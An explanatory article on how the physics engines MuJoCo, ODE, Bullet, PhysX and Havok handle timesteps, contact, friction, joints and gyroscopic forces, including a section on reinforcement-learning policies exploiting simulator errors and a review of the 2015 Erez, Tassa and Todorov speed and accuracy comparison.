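# Accuracy and exploitability of five physics engines: MuJoCo, Bullet, ODE, PhysX and Havok

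## What does a physics engine compute, and where do its errors come from?

A physics engine is a program that computes how bodies move, collide and slide against one another. It starts from the position and velocity of every body at one instant, works out the forces, computes the positions and velocities a few thousandths of a second later, and then repeats the process. Game developers use physics engines to make crates topple convincingly. Roboticists use them because a simulated robot can fall thousands of times without breaking, and machine-learning researchers use them to train controllers for robots and simulated creatures.

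Five engines appear often in this work. Emanuel Todorov's group at the University of Washington built MuJoCo for robotics. Bullet and ODE (the Open Dynamics Engine) are open-source engines that roboticists adopted early, PhysX comes from the chip maker Nvidia, and Havok is a commercial engine best known for its use in games. Erez, Tassa and Todorov, who note that they developed MuJoCo, compared all five in *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* (2015) and classed every one except MuJoCo as a gaming engine.

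### One timestep

An engine cuts time into short slices of equal length. Each slice is a timestep, written h. At h = 1 millisecond, one simulated second takes a thousand updates. Picture a robot's foot coming down on a floor. In each update the engine goes through roughly these steps:

1. **Detect contacts.** Collision code searches for shapes that touch or nearly touch. For each such pair it returns a point on each surface, the direction at right angles to the surfaces (the normal), and a distance d, which is positive across a gap and negative where the shapes intersect. The depth of that intersection is the overlap.
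2. **Sum the known forces.** These include gravity, motor torques, springs, dampers and the inertial effects of rotating limbs. Together with the masses they give the acceleration that the robot would have if it touched nothing.
3. **Solve for the joint and contact forces.** The contact solver computes how hard the floor pushes on the foot and how much friction it supplies.
4. **Update the velocities**, using all the forces.
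5. **Update the positions**, using the velocities.

The integrator is the rule used in the last two steps. The *Computation* chapter of MuJoCo's documentation splits the same sequence into 26 stages, but the outline is common to most engines.

Step 1 checks for contact only once per timestep. A foot moving at 5 m/s covers 5 cm in a 10 ms timestep, so it may already be inside the floor when the collision code first registers a contact. Some simulators instead compute the exact moment of each impact. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) describes these simulators as potentially more accurate but much slower, which is why most robotics simulators accept fixed timesteps and some overlap.

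### Contact and friction

Two rules govern what happens at the foot. The non-penetration condition concerns the normal direction. Write vₙ for the speed at which the surfaces separate at the end of the step and fₙ for the normal force. Then

0 ≤ d/h + vₙ, fₙ ≥ 0, and (d/h + vₙ) · fₙ = 0.

The first part prevents overlap at the end of the step. The second lets the floor push but not pull. The third requires at least one of the two quantities to be zero, so the floor pushes only on a foot that ends the step exactly on its surface.

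In the Coulomb model, friction acts along the contact surface and can be at most μ times the normal force, where μ is the friction coefficient. If the contact sticks, friction is as large as needed to prevent motion. If it slides, friction equals the limit and points opposite to the motion. A 1 kg box on a floor with μ = 0.5 presses down with 9.8 N, so friction can reach 4.9 N. A sideways push of 3 N doesn't move the box, while a push of 6 N accelerates it at about 1.1 m/s².

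These conditions are easy to solve for one box. A robot is harder, because the forces and the velocities at the end of the step depend on each other, and every contact affects the others. More than one set of forces may also satisfy the conditions. For example, a rigid four-legged table can share its weight among its legs in many ways without moving. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) shows that the forces an engine returns in such cases depend on its algorithm. The motion is the same, but simulated force readings may not match those of a real sensor. Engines simplify the contact problem in different ways, which causes much of the disagreement between them.

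Taken literally, the non-penetration condition requires an existing overlap to vanish within one step. Removing an overlap of 1 cm at h = 10 ms then takes a separating speed of 1 m/s, and a body that keeps this speed flies about 5 cm into the air. This is a contact artifact, meaning motion that starts at a contact but that real contact forces would not produce. Most engines therefore correct overlap gradually. Beker and colleagues explain that ODE and Bullet have a parameter for the fraction of the error to remove at each step. Setting it to 0.2 lowers the separating speed in this example to 0.2 m/s, but the bodies overlap for longer.

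### Cartesian and joint coordinates

Joints can raise the same difficulty, depending on how the engine describes a robot. In Cartesian coordinates, every body has six degrees of freedom, three for position and three for orientation, and the solver must enforce the joints as constraints. In joint coordinates, the engine stores only the joint angles, plus six numbers for the base if the robot can move freely.

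In Cartesian coordinates, a chain of five links, with five hinges connecting them to each other and to a fixed point, has 30 degrees of freedom and 25 constraints, because each hinge removes five of a body's six freedoms. In joint coordinates, five angles describe the same chain. If the solver enforces the 25 constraints imperfectly, the links separate slightly at the hinges, and the engine has to pull them back together, just as it pushes overlapping bodies apart. In joint coordinates the links cannot separate, because every combination of angles describes a chain with intact hinges. Erez and colleagues consider joint coordinates both faster and more accurate for robots. Loose objects don't get this advantage, because 27 free capsules, for example, have 162 degrees of freedom in either system.

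### Numerical error and model error

Erez and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a simulation departs from reality. Numerical error comes from advancing time in finite steps of length h, and it shrinks as h shrinks. Model error comes from an inaccurate description of the physical system, such as a wrong mass, a wrong friction coefficient or an incomplete contact law, and reducing h does not change it. Their accuracy measure, the consistency error, captures only numerical error because it compares an engine with itself at a very small timestep.

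A mass on a spring shows how numerical error behaves. With a mass of 1 kg and a stiffness of 100 N/m, the angular frequency ω is 10 rad/s and the acceleration at displacement x is −ω²x. The energy at velocity v is E = ½(v² + ω²x²), which stays constant in the exact solution.

The simplest integrator, explicit Euler, computes both new values from the old ones. With primes for the values after the step,

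x′ = x + hv
v′ = v − hω²x

Put these into the energy:

2E′ = v′² + ω²x′² = v² − 2hω²xv + h²ω⁴x² + ω²x² + 2hω²xv + h²ω²v²

The two terms in xv cancel, and what is left is

E′ = (1 + h²ω²) E

At h = 0.01 s, hω is 0.1, so every step multiplies the energy by 1.01. After one second, or 100 steps, the spring has 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 times its original energy, although nothing has pushed it. Cutting h to 1 ms reduces the gain over the same second from 170% to about 10%, but takes ten times as much computing.

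Semi-implicit Euler changes one symbol. It updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to update the position:

v′ = v − hω²x
x′ = x + hv′

To see what happens to the energy, write each change in a square as a difference times a sum:

v′² − v² = (v′ − v)(v′ + v) = −hω²x(v′ + v)
ω²(x′² − x²) = ω²(x′ − x)(x′ + x) = hω²v′(x′ + x)

Add the two lines. The terms in xv′ cancel, and

2E′ − 2E = hω²(x′v′ − xv)

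So the quantity 2E − hω²xv has the same value after every step. Since ω|xv| is never more than E, the second term is at most hωE in size. With hω = 0.1, the quantity therefore lies between 1.9E and 2.1E. If a spring is released from rest, its energy oscillates but stays within about 5% of the starting value, no matter how many steps the simulation runs.

The guarantee no longer holds once hω reaches 2, which for this spring means h = 0.2 s. MuJoCo's documentation gives the same limit for whole models, with ω as the highest natural frequency in the model, so one very stiff part can force a small timestep on an entire robot. MuJoCo's developers call semi-implicit Euler standard in physics simulation and "strictly better" than the explicit method, which MuJoCo does not offer.

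Numerical error can also remove energy. Implicit Euler computes the force from the position at the end of the step. Each step is an explicit Euler step run backwards in time, so it divides the energy by 1.01 where explicit Euler multiplies it by 1.01. After one second the spring has only 37% of its energy left. The simulation is very stable, but it models the spring poorly. Higher-order integrators are more accurate on smooth motion. An integrator of order n has a total error proportional to hⁿ. The Euler methods have n = 1, whereas the fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, which evaluates the forces four times per step, loses about a millionth of this spring's energy in a second. Higher-order integrators lose this advantage at impacts, where velocities jump.

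Suppose the real spring has a stiffness of 110 N/m and the engine uses 100. After one second, the simulated mass lags the real one by about 0.49 radians. The timing error of semi-implicit Euler at h = 0.01 s is only about 0.004 radians, so measuring the spring's stiffness more accurately would improve the prediction far more than reducing h.

Sources of error are harder to separate when bodies are in contact. Le Lidec and colleagues list three: an imprecise solution of the contact problem, the contact model itself, and the timestep. Imprecise solutions are common because solvers improve their answer iteratively and engines limit the number of iterations. Bullet's solver may reach a fixed maximum and return an unfinished result, according to *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021). The direct remedy is to allow more iterations.

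Some errors come from the model but shrink with the timestep h. For example, one popular simplification of the contact rules makes a sliding body hover above the surface at a height of h times the friction coefficient μ times the sliding speed. At 1 m/s with μ = 0.5, that is 5 mm for h = 10 ms and 0.5 mm for h = 1 ms. Where several rigid contacts act at once, there may be no single exact answer for a simulation to approach. MuJoCo's developers point out that Coulomb friction is not well defined in continuous time, and that different ways of taking h to zero can lead to different motions.

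### Reinforcement learning and exploits

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller, called a policy, is usually a neural network that maps observations such as joint angles to actions such as motor torques. A reward scores each moment, for example by forward speed minus a penalty for effort. As the policy acts in the engine, an algorithm adjusts it to make actions that led to high scores more likely. Training takes millions of trials and, by the estimate of Le Lidec and colleagues, billions of calls to the simulator. Robotics teams then usually run the policy on the real robot without further training. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) describes this approach as the dominant one and criticises it for tying teams to a single simulator. The policy trains only on the engine's physics, so if exploiting an error raises the score, the algorithm does not discourage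 it.

An exploit is a behaviour whose reward disappears when the engine error it depends on is removed. If an engine used explicit Euler, a creature rewarded for jumping high could let its springy leg vibrate for a second before take-off, which would multiply the energy in the spring by 2.7. Replacing the integrator with one that doesn't add energy would remove the extra height, and further training would not bring it back.

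A search for the best policy will find such errors even when they are as likely to lower a score as to raise it. Suppose ten policies are each truly worth 100 points, and the engine independently scores each one 10 points too high or too low with equal probability. The best score among the ten will almost always be 110. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the general effect as the simulation optimization bias, which is the expected best score in simulation minus the best expected score under the true physics, and is never negative. According to the paper, any optimisation method will turn a simulator's imperfections into a "virtual" improvement.

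An extreme case comes from a simulator that, unlike the five engines, is a neural network trained on recordings of a walking robot. None of the 10,000 recorded rows contained a fall. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports that policies trained in such networks fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes simulated by the network, but in all 80 episodes when physics replaced the network.

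Overfitting to an engine can look like exploiting its errors. Suppose the creature on the springy leg learns, in an engine with a sound integrator, to time its hops to a stiffness of 100 N/m. On a leg of 110 N/m, its timing drifts and it stumbles. Its reward drops, as it would for an exploit, but the hopping was physically possible, and a little retraining restores it. The bias formula does not distinguish the two cases. Neither does sim-to-sim transfer, which means running a policy, without retraining, in an engine other than the one it was trained in. To call something an exploit, one has to identify the error and show that the reward came from it.

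Other errors only hinder the policy. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) traced one to PhysX 5.3.1, whose collision code could return a false contact in a task where a robot puts a can in a basket. A false contact can ruin an attempt that was going well, so fixing the error should raise the policy's score.

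## How do the five engines differ in the way they handle joints and contact?

In 2015 the main difference between the five engines was their choice of coordinates. MuJoCo used joint coordinates, while ODE, Bullet, PhysX and Havok normally used Cartesian ones. Erez and colleagues trace the Cartesian design to an early engine called MathEngine, whose methods, if not its code, many later engines adopted. The developers of Bullet, PhysX and Havok were already adding joint coordinates as an option, so readers need to know an engine's version and settings, as well as its name, to tell which method produced a result.

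### MuJoCo

On MuJoCo's home page, the developers give its purpose as model-based optimisation, which means using the simulator inside a search for good controllers or designs. Its equation of motion is

M v̇ + c = τ + Jᵀ f

Here v holds the joint velocities, M the inertias of the limbs as felt at the joints, c gravity and the effects of rotating limbs, τ the motor torques and other applied forces, and f the contact forces, which Jᵀ converts into torques at the joints. An ordinary hinge adds nothing to f, but if the last bar of a linkage connects back to the first, MuJoCo needs a constraint force to close the loop, as a Cartesian engine would. In MuJoCo's documentation, the developers advise against representing every joint with constraint forces, because the simulation would be slower and less accurate.

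Finding f is hard because the non-penetration condition and Coulomb friction together produce an NP-hard problem, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. MuJoCo relaxes the non-penetration condition and allows the floor to push on a foot that is already moving away. Its solver then looks for the accelerations that minimise a convex cost, which rises as the motion departs from what it would have been without contact and as it violates the contact constraints. The cost is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point, so a four-legged table gets one definite set of leg forces, though not necessarily those of a real table.

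Softness also lets MuJoCo's developers compute forces from a recorded or planned movement. If someone leans on a perfectly rigid wall without moving, you can't tell from their motion how hard they are pushing. If the wall gives a little, you can work out the force from the depth of the dent.

They defend soft contact on physical grounds as well. Robot feet and fingertips are usually soft, and a rubber sole that is recovering its shape really does push on the floor while it moves away. MuJoCo's softness follows a formula, however, and the formula doesn't behave like rubber in every respect. For a single contact, the acceleration along the normal is

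a = s · a_ref + (1 − s) · a₀, with a_ref = −b vₙ − k d

The fraction s, between 0 and 1, is a setting that the developers call the impedance. The acceleration without any contact force is a₀, and a_ref is the pull of a virtual spring of stiffness k and a damper of strength b. For a box at rest on the floor, a and vₙ are zero and a₀ is −9.8 m/s². The overlap must then satisfy

k × overlap = 9.8 (1 − s)/s

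With k = 1,000 per second squared, the box settles 1.1 mm into the floor when s = 0.9 and 0.1 mm when s = 0.99. This depth does not depend on the box's mass, so a 100 kg box sinks exactly as far as a 1 kg box, whereas a real rubber mat yields more under the heavier one. MuJoCo also does not model the time a material takes to recover its shape. If a finger presses into foam, pulls back quickly and presses again, the simulated foam has fully recovered by the second press, but real foam may not have.

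MuJoCo's friction is soft too, so a foot under a steady sideways load creeps. ETH Zurich's *RaiSim*, a benchmark page by the developers of a competing simulator, reports this creep in the simulated feet of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in MuJoCo 1.5. The testers stopped it by switching on a "no-slip" pass, which solves the friction forces a second time as if friction were hard. MuJoCo's developers call this pass an ad-hoc correction that can occasionally make models with many interacting contacts unstable.

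MuJoCo can solve this minimization problem with three algorithms. Newton's method is the default, and conjugate gradients are an alternative. The third, projected Gauss-Seidel (PGS), improves one force at a time while holding the others fixed, and repeats this sweep over all the forces. PGS used to be MuJoCo's default and is the most common algorithm in physics simulators. MuJoCo's developers report that 10 sweeps are enough for typical robot models.

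The choice of integrator can change the result more than the choice of solver. MuJoCo's Euler integrator is semi-implicit but treats joint damping implicitly, which keeps strongly damped joints stable. The developers now recommend the implicitfast integrator, which extends the implicit treatment to other velocity-dependent forces, such as damping in motors and tendons. For systems that conserve energy, they recommend fourth-order Runge-Kutta. In their example, a complicated pendulum quickly diverges under Euler and implicitfast, loses energy under the fully implicit integrator, and conserves energy well under Runge-Kutta. In September 2026 they added an integrator called discrete, which solves for the contact forces and the new velocities in one operation. It keeps stiff springs stable at large timesteps but adds some damping.

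In 2015 MuJoCo was a commercial product. DeepMind later bought it and released it as a free precompiled library (DeepMind, 2021). Tassa and Tunyasuvunakool (2022) announced in *Open-sourcing MuJoCo* that the whole codebase was public. MuJoCo Warp, a rewrite of the engine for Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), became official in a later release (yuvaltassa, *MuJoCo 3.5*). Nvidia and Google DeepMind maintain it together.

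### ODE

Russell Smith and several contributors wrote ODE for interactive simulation of vehicles, legged creatures and objects in virtual reality. According to ODE's *Manual*, the engine emphasises speed and stability over physical accuracy, and its first-order integrator is unsuitable for quantitative engineering.

ODE treats a contact as a temporary joint. The user's program creates one for each contact point before a step and removes it afterwards. Joints and contacts therefore go through the same equations, and the same two parameters govern their errors. The error reduction parameter, ERP, is ODE's setting for the gradual correction of overlap, and it applies to joint errors as well. Its default is 0.2, and the *Manual* recommends values from 0.1 to 0.8. Even a value of 1 would not remove the whole error, because of other approximations in the engine. Constraint force mixing, CFM, sets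 the softness. ODE's constraint equation is

J v = c + CFM · λ

where J v is the relative velocity at the joint or contact, c is the velocity that the constraint demands, and λ is the force that enforces it. If CFM is zero, the constraint is hard. If CFM is positive, the constraint gives way in proportion to the force, and the equations also become easier to solve numerically.

Together the two parameters imitate a spring of stiffness kₚ with a damper of strength k_d. Rearranging the *Manual*'s formulas gives

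kₚ = ERP / (h · CFM) and k_d = (1 − ERP) / CFM

Contact stiffness depends on the timestep h. With the single-precision default CFM of 10⁻⁵, an ERP of 0.2 and h = 10 ms, the contact acts like a spring of 2 million N/m, and a 1 kg box sinks about 0.005 mm into the floor. At h = 1 ms the stiffness is 20 million N/m, so a user who shortens the timestep from 10 ms to 1 ms to check a simulation's accuracy also makes the floor ten times stiffer, unless they recompute both parameters. The *Manual* warns against changing h during a run because the depth at which an object rests depends on h. A varying timestep therefore makes the object jitter and may add energy.

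ODE has two more settings that reduce contact artifacts. One caps the speed at which the engine pushes overlapping bodies apart, which is unlimited by default. The other defines a thin surface layer into which bodies can sink before the engine corrects them, so that a resting contact doesn't break and re-form at every step.

For friction, the user chooses between two approximations. The faster one treats μ as a maximum force, regardless of the object's weight, so in SI units a user who enters 0.5 as a coefficient gets a limit of half a newton. The more realistic one first computes the normal forces as if there were no friction, then multiplies them by μ to set fixed friction limits along two perpendicular directions.

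Separate limits in two directions make friction too strong on the diagonal. For the 1 kg box on a floor with μ = 0.5, Coulomb friction can resist 4.9 N in any direction. In ODE, friction can reach 4.9 N along each axis at once, which adds up to 6.9 N diagonally, so a diagonal push of 6 N fails to move the box when it should. MuJoCo also offers a simplified, pyramid-shaped friction limit, but it lies inside the Coulomb limit and allows only 3.5 N on the diagonal, so a diagonal push of 4 N moves the box when it should not. MuJoCo's elliptic setting removes this error. A foot can therefore slip in one engine and hold in another with the same μ, and whether it slips can depend on which way it points relative to the friction axes.

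ODE has two solvers. The accurate one treats all constraints as one large matrix, and its computing time grows with the cube of the number of constraints. The faster one, QuickStep, sweeps through the constraints 20 times by default, so its time grows in proportion to their number. According to the *Manual*, QuickStep is inaccurate when the equations are close to having no unique solution, as with a robot standing on several legs. Erez and colleagues could not get stable runs from the large-matrix solver in their tests, so their ODE results come from QuickStep with 50 sweeps.

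Of the five engines, ODE has changed least. In 2015 it was the only one without a joint-coordinate option. The Open Source Robotics Foundation had written implicit joint damping for it, but the official version did not yet include the code. ETH Zurich tested version 0.15.2, from June 2017, found that it still lacked joint coordinates, and described the engine as no longer actively maintained. That may be an overstatement, since a developer on the *ode-users* mailing list reported a successful code commit in January 2024 or later.

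### Bullet

Erwin Coumans developed Bullet, an open-source engine for games, computer graphics and robotics, released under the permissive zlib licence. In 2015 it had two ways of simulating a robot.

The older one is Cartesian. A small joint error affects even the measurement of a joint angle, because the two links of a hinge may have different axis directions. Erez and colleagues had to average the two axes to compute the joint's velocity. Bullet's built-in damping also used unusual units. A user specified roughly what fraction of the velocity should be kept at the next timestep, so the same number gives stronger or weaker damping as the timestep h changes. Erez and colleagues replaced it with explicit damping torques to match the other engines, although they considered Bullet's version likely to be more stable.

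Bullet's newer method uses joint coordinates and Featherstone's algorithm, which computes the motion of a chain by passing forces and accelerations from link to link. In 2015 it behaved unexpectedly in some simulations with contact, so Erez and colleagues ran it only on models without contact. By version 2.88, ETH Zurich listed simulation in joint coordinates among Bullet's regular features. Benchmarks from before and after this change may describe different methods, even if both are labelled "Bullet".

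Bullet 2.88 handles joints and contacts with a sequential-impulse solver. The solver goes through the joint and contact constraints one at a time, applying the impulse (force multiplied by the time it acts) that corrects the velocity at each. Each correction disturbs the neighbouring contacts, so the solver repeats the process.

For their general tests, the ETH Zurich researchers set ERP and CFM to zero in both Bullet and ODE. They argued that error correction has no basis in physics, adds energy or momentum, and hides how well the solver performs. This suits a test of solvers, but most users leave some correction on, so bodies in their simulations will overlap less, and energy will be conserved less well, than the test results suggest.

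In *Unreal Robotics Lab*, Embley-Riches, Liu and colleagues (2025), who built a simulator on MuJoCo, describe Bullet as popular for reinforcement learning and for robots that handle objects, but less precise than MuJoCo.

### PhysX

Erez and colleagues tested PhysX, which began as a game engine, with ordinary Cartesian joints. PhysX also had an option for jointed figures, called articulations, but these did not use true joint coordinates. Each articulation joint had three rotational degrees of freedom, so a hinge required very tight limits on the two unwanted ones, and the programming interface had no direct way to read a joint angle. Erez and colleagues left the articulation results out of their comparison.

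Nvidia replaced this design in PhysX 4, released in 2018, with articulations in joint coordinates, which robot simulators now use for arms and legs. According to Nvidia's *Rigid Body Dynamics*, PhysX keeps a linear and an angular velocity for each loose object and changes both in response to gravity, applied forces, collisions and joints.

PhysX users can also choose between two contact solvers. The older one, PGS, is the sweeping method that MuJoCo also offers. Version 4 added temporal Gauss-Seidel, or TGS, which splits the timestep into short substeps and updates the remaining overlap and joint error as it goes. TGS handles heavy loads on light links, which are common in robots, better than PGS does. The solver setting is therefore worth checking when two PhysX results disagree.

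According to EncycloReader, a copy of Wikipedia, Nvidia released PhysX's source code in December 2018 under a BSD licence that covered computers and mobile devices but not game consoles. It released the source code of PhysX 5 in November 2022. PhysX appeals to machine learning researchers mainly because it can run on GPUs, which allows thousands of robots to train at once.

### Havok

There is little published evidence about Havok. Erez and colleagues tested its Cartesian solver but not its joint-coordinate option. Havok had no infinite ground plane, so they used a large box as the floor. It also had no function for reading a hinge's angle. They tried several workarounds, including some suggested by Havok's engineers, but none worked well enough to run a joint controller, so they left Havok out of the grasping test.

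Embley-Riches and colleagues, who did not test Havok, still class it with the engines that excel at real-time destruction and particle effects but are not optimised for precise joints or soft contact. None of the robot simulators in the table below runs on Havok, which may explain why roboticists have published so little about it. The 2015 results are weak evidence about the version that game studios use today.

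### The gyroscopic term

PhysX and Havok had another shortcoming in 2015, which had nothing to do with joints or contact. When a body spins about an axis other than one of its principal axes (for a box, the three directions parallel to its edges), its angular momentum points in a different direction from its spin. If no torque acts on the body, the angular momentum has to stay fixed in space, so the spin must change as the body turns. This is why a book tossed into the air with a twist usually wobbles. The gyroscopic term produces the wobble. In the body's own frame, with spin ω and inertias I,

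I ω̇ = −ω × (I ω)

Some authors call the right-hand side a Coriolis force. Erez and colleagues reported that PhysX and Havok ignored it, and they considered both engines unsuitable for robotics where accuracy matters.

A flat 12 kg board measuring 1 m by 1.41 m has moments of inertia of 1 kg·m² about its long axis, 2 about its short axis and 3 about the axis through its face. If it spins at 1 rad/s about both the long axis and the face axis, then ω = (1, 0, 1). Multiplying each component by its inertia gives an angular momentum of (1, 0, 3). The right-hand side of the equation is (0, 2, 0), so the board should begin to turn about its short axis with an acceleration of 1 rad/s².

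Without the gyroscopic term, the board keeps spinning steadily about its original axis. After half a turn, 2.2 seconds later, the long axis and the face axis have changed places, so the inertias along the original directions are now 3, 2 and 1. The spin is still (1, 0, 1), so the angular momentum has become (3, 0, 1). Its length is the same, but its direction has turned by 53 degrees (the cosine of the angle is 6/10). No torque acts on the board, yet it moves as if a torque of 2 N·m did. The kinetic energy is 2 joules before and after, so checking energy conservation would not reveal the error.

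The error is zero for a sphere or a cube, and for any body that spins exactly about a principal axis. Otherwise it grows with the square of the spin speed, so a board turning ten times more slowly would experience a false torque of only 0.02 N·m. The error would therefore matter for a creature that somersaults but hardly at all for a slow robot arm handling boxes.

Game engines left out the gyroscopic term as a crude way to keep simulations stable. MuJoCo's developers note that integrating gyroscopic forces explicitly can add energy to a fast-spinning irregular body until the simulation diverges. In their example, the simulation of an ellipsoid rolling down a slope quickly diverges under MuJoCo's Euler integrator. ODE computed the term semi-implicitly in 2015, and Bullet 2.88's robotics interface computes it implicitly by default.

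MuJoCo has also changed its treatment. According to its changelog, the implicitfast integrator now handles the gyroscopic term implicitly for free bodies in all environments, whereas its previous method worked only in a vacuum and without contacts. Spinning bodies no longer gain energy under implicitfast, but tumbling ones lose a little. The loss per step is proportional to (hω)², where h is the timestep and ω is the spin rate, so halving the timestep quarters the loss per step and halves the loss per second. For tumbling bodies that must conserve energy over long runs, the developers recommend Runge-Kutta.

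Embley-Riches and colleagues still write that PhysX omits Coriolis forces, which is out of date as a general description of the engine. NVIDIA's references for PhysX 5.3.0 and 5.5.1 both list a setting, eENABLE_GYROSCOPIC_FORCES, that computes the gyroscopic term for a rigid body. The setting is also available in NVIDIA's Omniverse, the platform on which Isaac Sim runs. But the claim still holds for any body that has the setting switched off, and users can't tell from the version number whether it is on. Anyone who uses PhysX to study spinning objects should check the setting, or simulate the board above and see whether it wobbles.

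### Which simulators use which engine?

Most roboticists use an engine through a simulator, which adds robot models, sensors, graphics and default settings. Some simulators offer a choice of engines. Gazebo supports ODE, Bullet, Simbody and DART, with ODE as the default according to ETH Zurich. CoppeliaSim, formerly V-REP, offers Bullet, ODE and MuJoCo, among others. Results from either simulator are therefore incomplete without the name of the engine. PyBullet is the Python interface to Bullet, and Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and SAPIEN run on PhysX.

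Simulators can also change the physics through their defaults. CoppeliaSim V4.9.0 upgraded to MuJoCo 3.2.6, made implicitfast the default integrator and set the default armature to 2 (coppelia, 2025, *CoppeliaSim V4.9.0 has been released*). Armature is extra inertia at a joint, usually representing a motor's rotor. A robot can therefore move differently after an upgrade even if its model has not changed.

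Newton is a newer GPU simulator that can use MuJoCo Warp as its solver. By default, it selects the implicitfast integrator, pyramidal friction and the Newton method, an algorithm that long predates the simulator. Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* guide warns that MuJoCo supports only convex collision shapes and replaces other meshes with their convex hulls. A mug would lose its hollow interior and the gap behind its handle.

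The name "Isaac" no longer identifies a single engine. Isaac Lab, Nvidia's framework for robot learning, normally runs on PhysX but has an experimental option to use Newton with MuJoCo Warp. With this option, according to Nvidia's *Solver Transitioning* guide, the user sets the amount of memory for contact and other constraints in advance. If it is too small, the simulation may miss some contacts, and a robot's foot could pass through the floor.

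The table gives the latest state that the sources above document, which for Bullet, ODE and Havok is older than 2026.

| Engine | In 2015 | Latest documented state | Contact and overlap | Gyroscopic term | Licence | Simulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | Joint coordinates; Euler or Runge-Kutta | Five integrators, including "discrete" (September 2026); GPU version, MuJoCo Warp | Soft and convex; virtual spring-damper; Newton solver by default | Yes; implicit for free bodies under implicitfast | Commercial in 2015, open source since 2022 | Newton (through MuJoCo Warp), CoppeliaSim, Isaac Lab (experimental, through Newton) |
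| ODE | Cartesian only | Cartesian only in 0.15.2 (2017); some developer activity since | Hard by default; ERP and CFM; large-matrix solver or QuickStep | Yes, semi-implicit | LGPL or BSD-style | Gazebo, CoppeliaSim |
| Bullet | Cartesian; unfinished joint-coordinate option | Joint coordinates a regular feature by 2.88 | Sequential impulses; ERP and CFM | Yes; implicit by default in the 2.88 robotics interface | zlib | PyBullet, Gazebo, CoppeliaSim |
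| PhysX | Cartesian; articulations without true joint coordinates | Joint-coordinate articulations since version 4; runs on GPUs | PGS or TGS solver | Ignored in 2015; available as a setting by 5.3.0 | BSD since 2018 | Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim, SAPIEN, Isaac Lab |
| Havok | Cartesian; untested joint-coordinate option | No later robotics test | Cartesian solver in the 2015 tests | Ignored in 2015; current state not established | Proprietary | None of those named here |

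## What did the 2015 comparison of the five engines measure and find?

Erez and colleagues measured the speed, accuracy and stability of five physics engines on identical models, and presented the comparison at the ICRA robotics conference in Seattle in May 2015. They had seen simulation problems in a well-funded project, the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, in which research teams controlled a simulated humanoid, Atlas, that ran in ODE. By their account, the simulation was "borderline usable" for at least six months of the nine-month programme, and grasping with a many-jointed hand was a problem for even longer. They wondered how a single research group could expect to do better. The results apply to the software as it was in 2015, running on one desktop processor, an i7-3930K, under Windows 8.1.

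### One model in five engines

Most of the engines had no built-in way to read a robot model from a file, so the testers wrote each model once, in MuJoCo's XML format. MuJoCo loaded the file, and the testers' code copied the resulting bodies, joints and collision shapes into the other engines. They thought the choice of format did not matter, since another format such as URDF would have led to the same models. In each engine, their code then created a simulation in a given state, advanced it by one timestep under given joint torques, and recorded the position and velocity of every body.

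They also limited the models to features that all five engines shared:

- The only joints were hinges, although a whole robot could float freely.
- The only collision shapes were spheres and capsules (cylinders with rounded ends) on a flat floor. Boxes and meshes, they thought, deserved a comparison of their own.
- Contacts had Coulomb friction but no rolling friction and no restitution, which is the bounciness of an impact.
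- Apart from contact and joint forces, only gravity, motor torques and joint springs and dampers acted on the bodies.

The 2015 comparison used four systems that fit within these limits. In the grasp system, an arm and hand with 35 degrees of freedom, modelled after the Shadow Hand robot, grip a capsule and swing it around. A spring of 0.4 N·m/rad pulls each finger joint towards a closed fist, and a damper of 0.005 N·m·s/rad resists the joint's motion. This system is the hardest of the four to simulate because it combines heavy arm links with light finger links and has many simultaneous contacts.

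The humanoid has 25 degrees of freedom. It falls to the floor and wiggles there while its motors apply sinusoidal torques. The planar chain has five bodies and five frictionless hinges, arranged so that the bodies never collide. It has no motors and swings from its initial velocities. In the last system, 27 capsules drop onto the floor. Erez and colleagues acknowledged that this system had little to do with robotics, but included it because it resembles the object-stacking demonstrations for which game developers optimise their engines.

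### The consistency measure

Earlier comparisons mostly used simple cases with a known exact solution. Erez and colleagues doubted that success on such cases would carry over to robots, where the difficulty lies in many interacting contacts and large mass ratios. A working robot doesn't conserve energy or momentum either, so those quantities offer no check on it. They therefore compared each engine with itself, reasoning that numerical error vanishes as the timestep h goes to zero. The procedure has four steps:

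1. Run the system at h = 1/64 ms, which takes 64,000 updates per simulated second, and keep the result as that engine's reference.
2. Restart the engine from a state on the reference run and simulate a short piece with a larger h.
3. Measure how far the bodies end up from their reference positions, in metres. This is the consistency error.
4. Average over ten pieces, then repeat for each timestep, doubling h until it reaches 32 ms.

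The pieces have to be short because small differences grow. Suppose a coarse run of the tumbling humanoid is 0.01 mm off the reference and the gap doubles every tenth of a second. After one second the gap is about 1 cm, and after two seconds the runs are unrelated. A perfect integrator that started 0.01 mm away would diverge in the same way, so a two-second comparison would mostly measure how chaotic the humanoid's motion is.

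The testers plotted the error against the real-time factor, which is the simulated time divided by the computing time. A larger timestep h makes a simulation faster but less accurate, so each engine has a curve instead of a single score. An engine with slow updates can still perform better than one with faster updates if its results stay accurate at large timesteps.

### Raw speed

The table gives speed in thousands of updates per second. At a time step of h = 1 ms, these numbers are also the real-time factors, so MuJoCo simulated the humanoid at 14.5 times real time.

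| System | MuJoCo (Euler) | ODE | Bullet | PhysX | Havok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 6.5 | 6 | 2.9 | 3 | 3.7 |
| Humanoid | 14.5 | 9.1 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 5 |
| Planar chain | 243.2 | 36 | 22.8 (81.4 in joint coordinates) | 6.4 | 23.8 |
| 27 capsules | 3.6 | 23.7 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 6.2 |

MuJoCo was the fastest engine on the three systems with joints. It was nearly seven times faster than ODE on the chain, 1.6 times faster on the humanoid and only 8% faster on the grasp. The testers ran ODE with 50 solver sweeps, 2.5 times its default, because an earlier test for the Gazebo simulator had found that ODE needed that many to match the accuracy of Bullet and DART. With its default settings, ODE would have been faster but less accurate.

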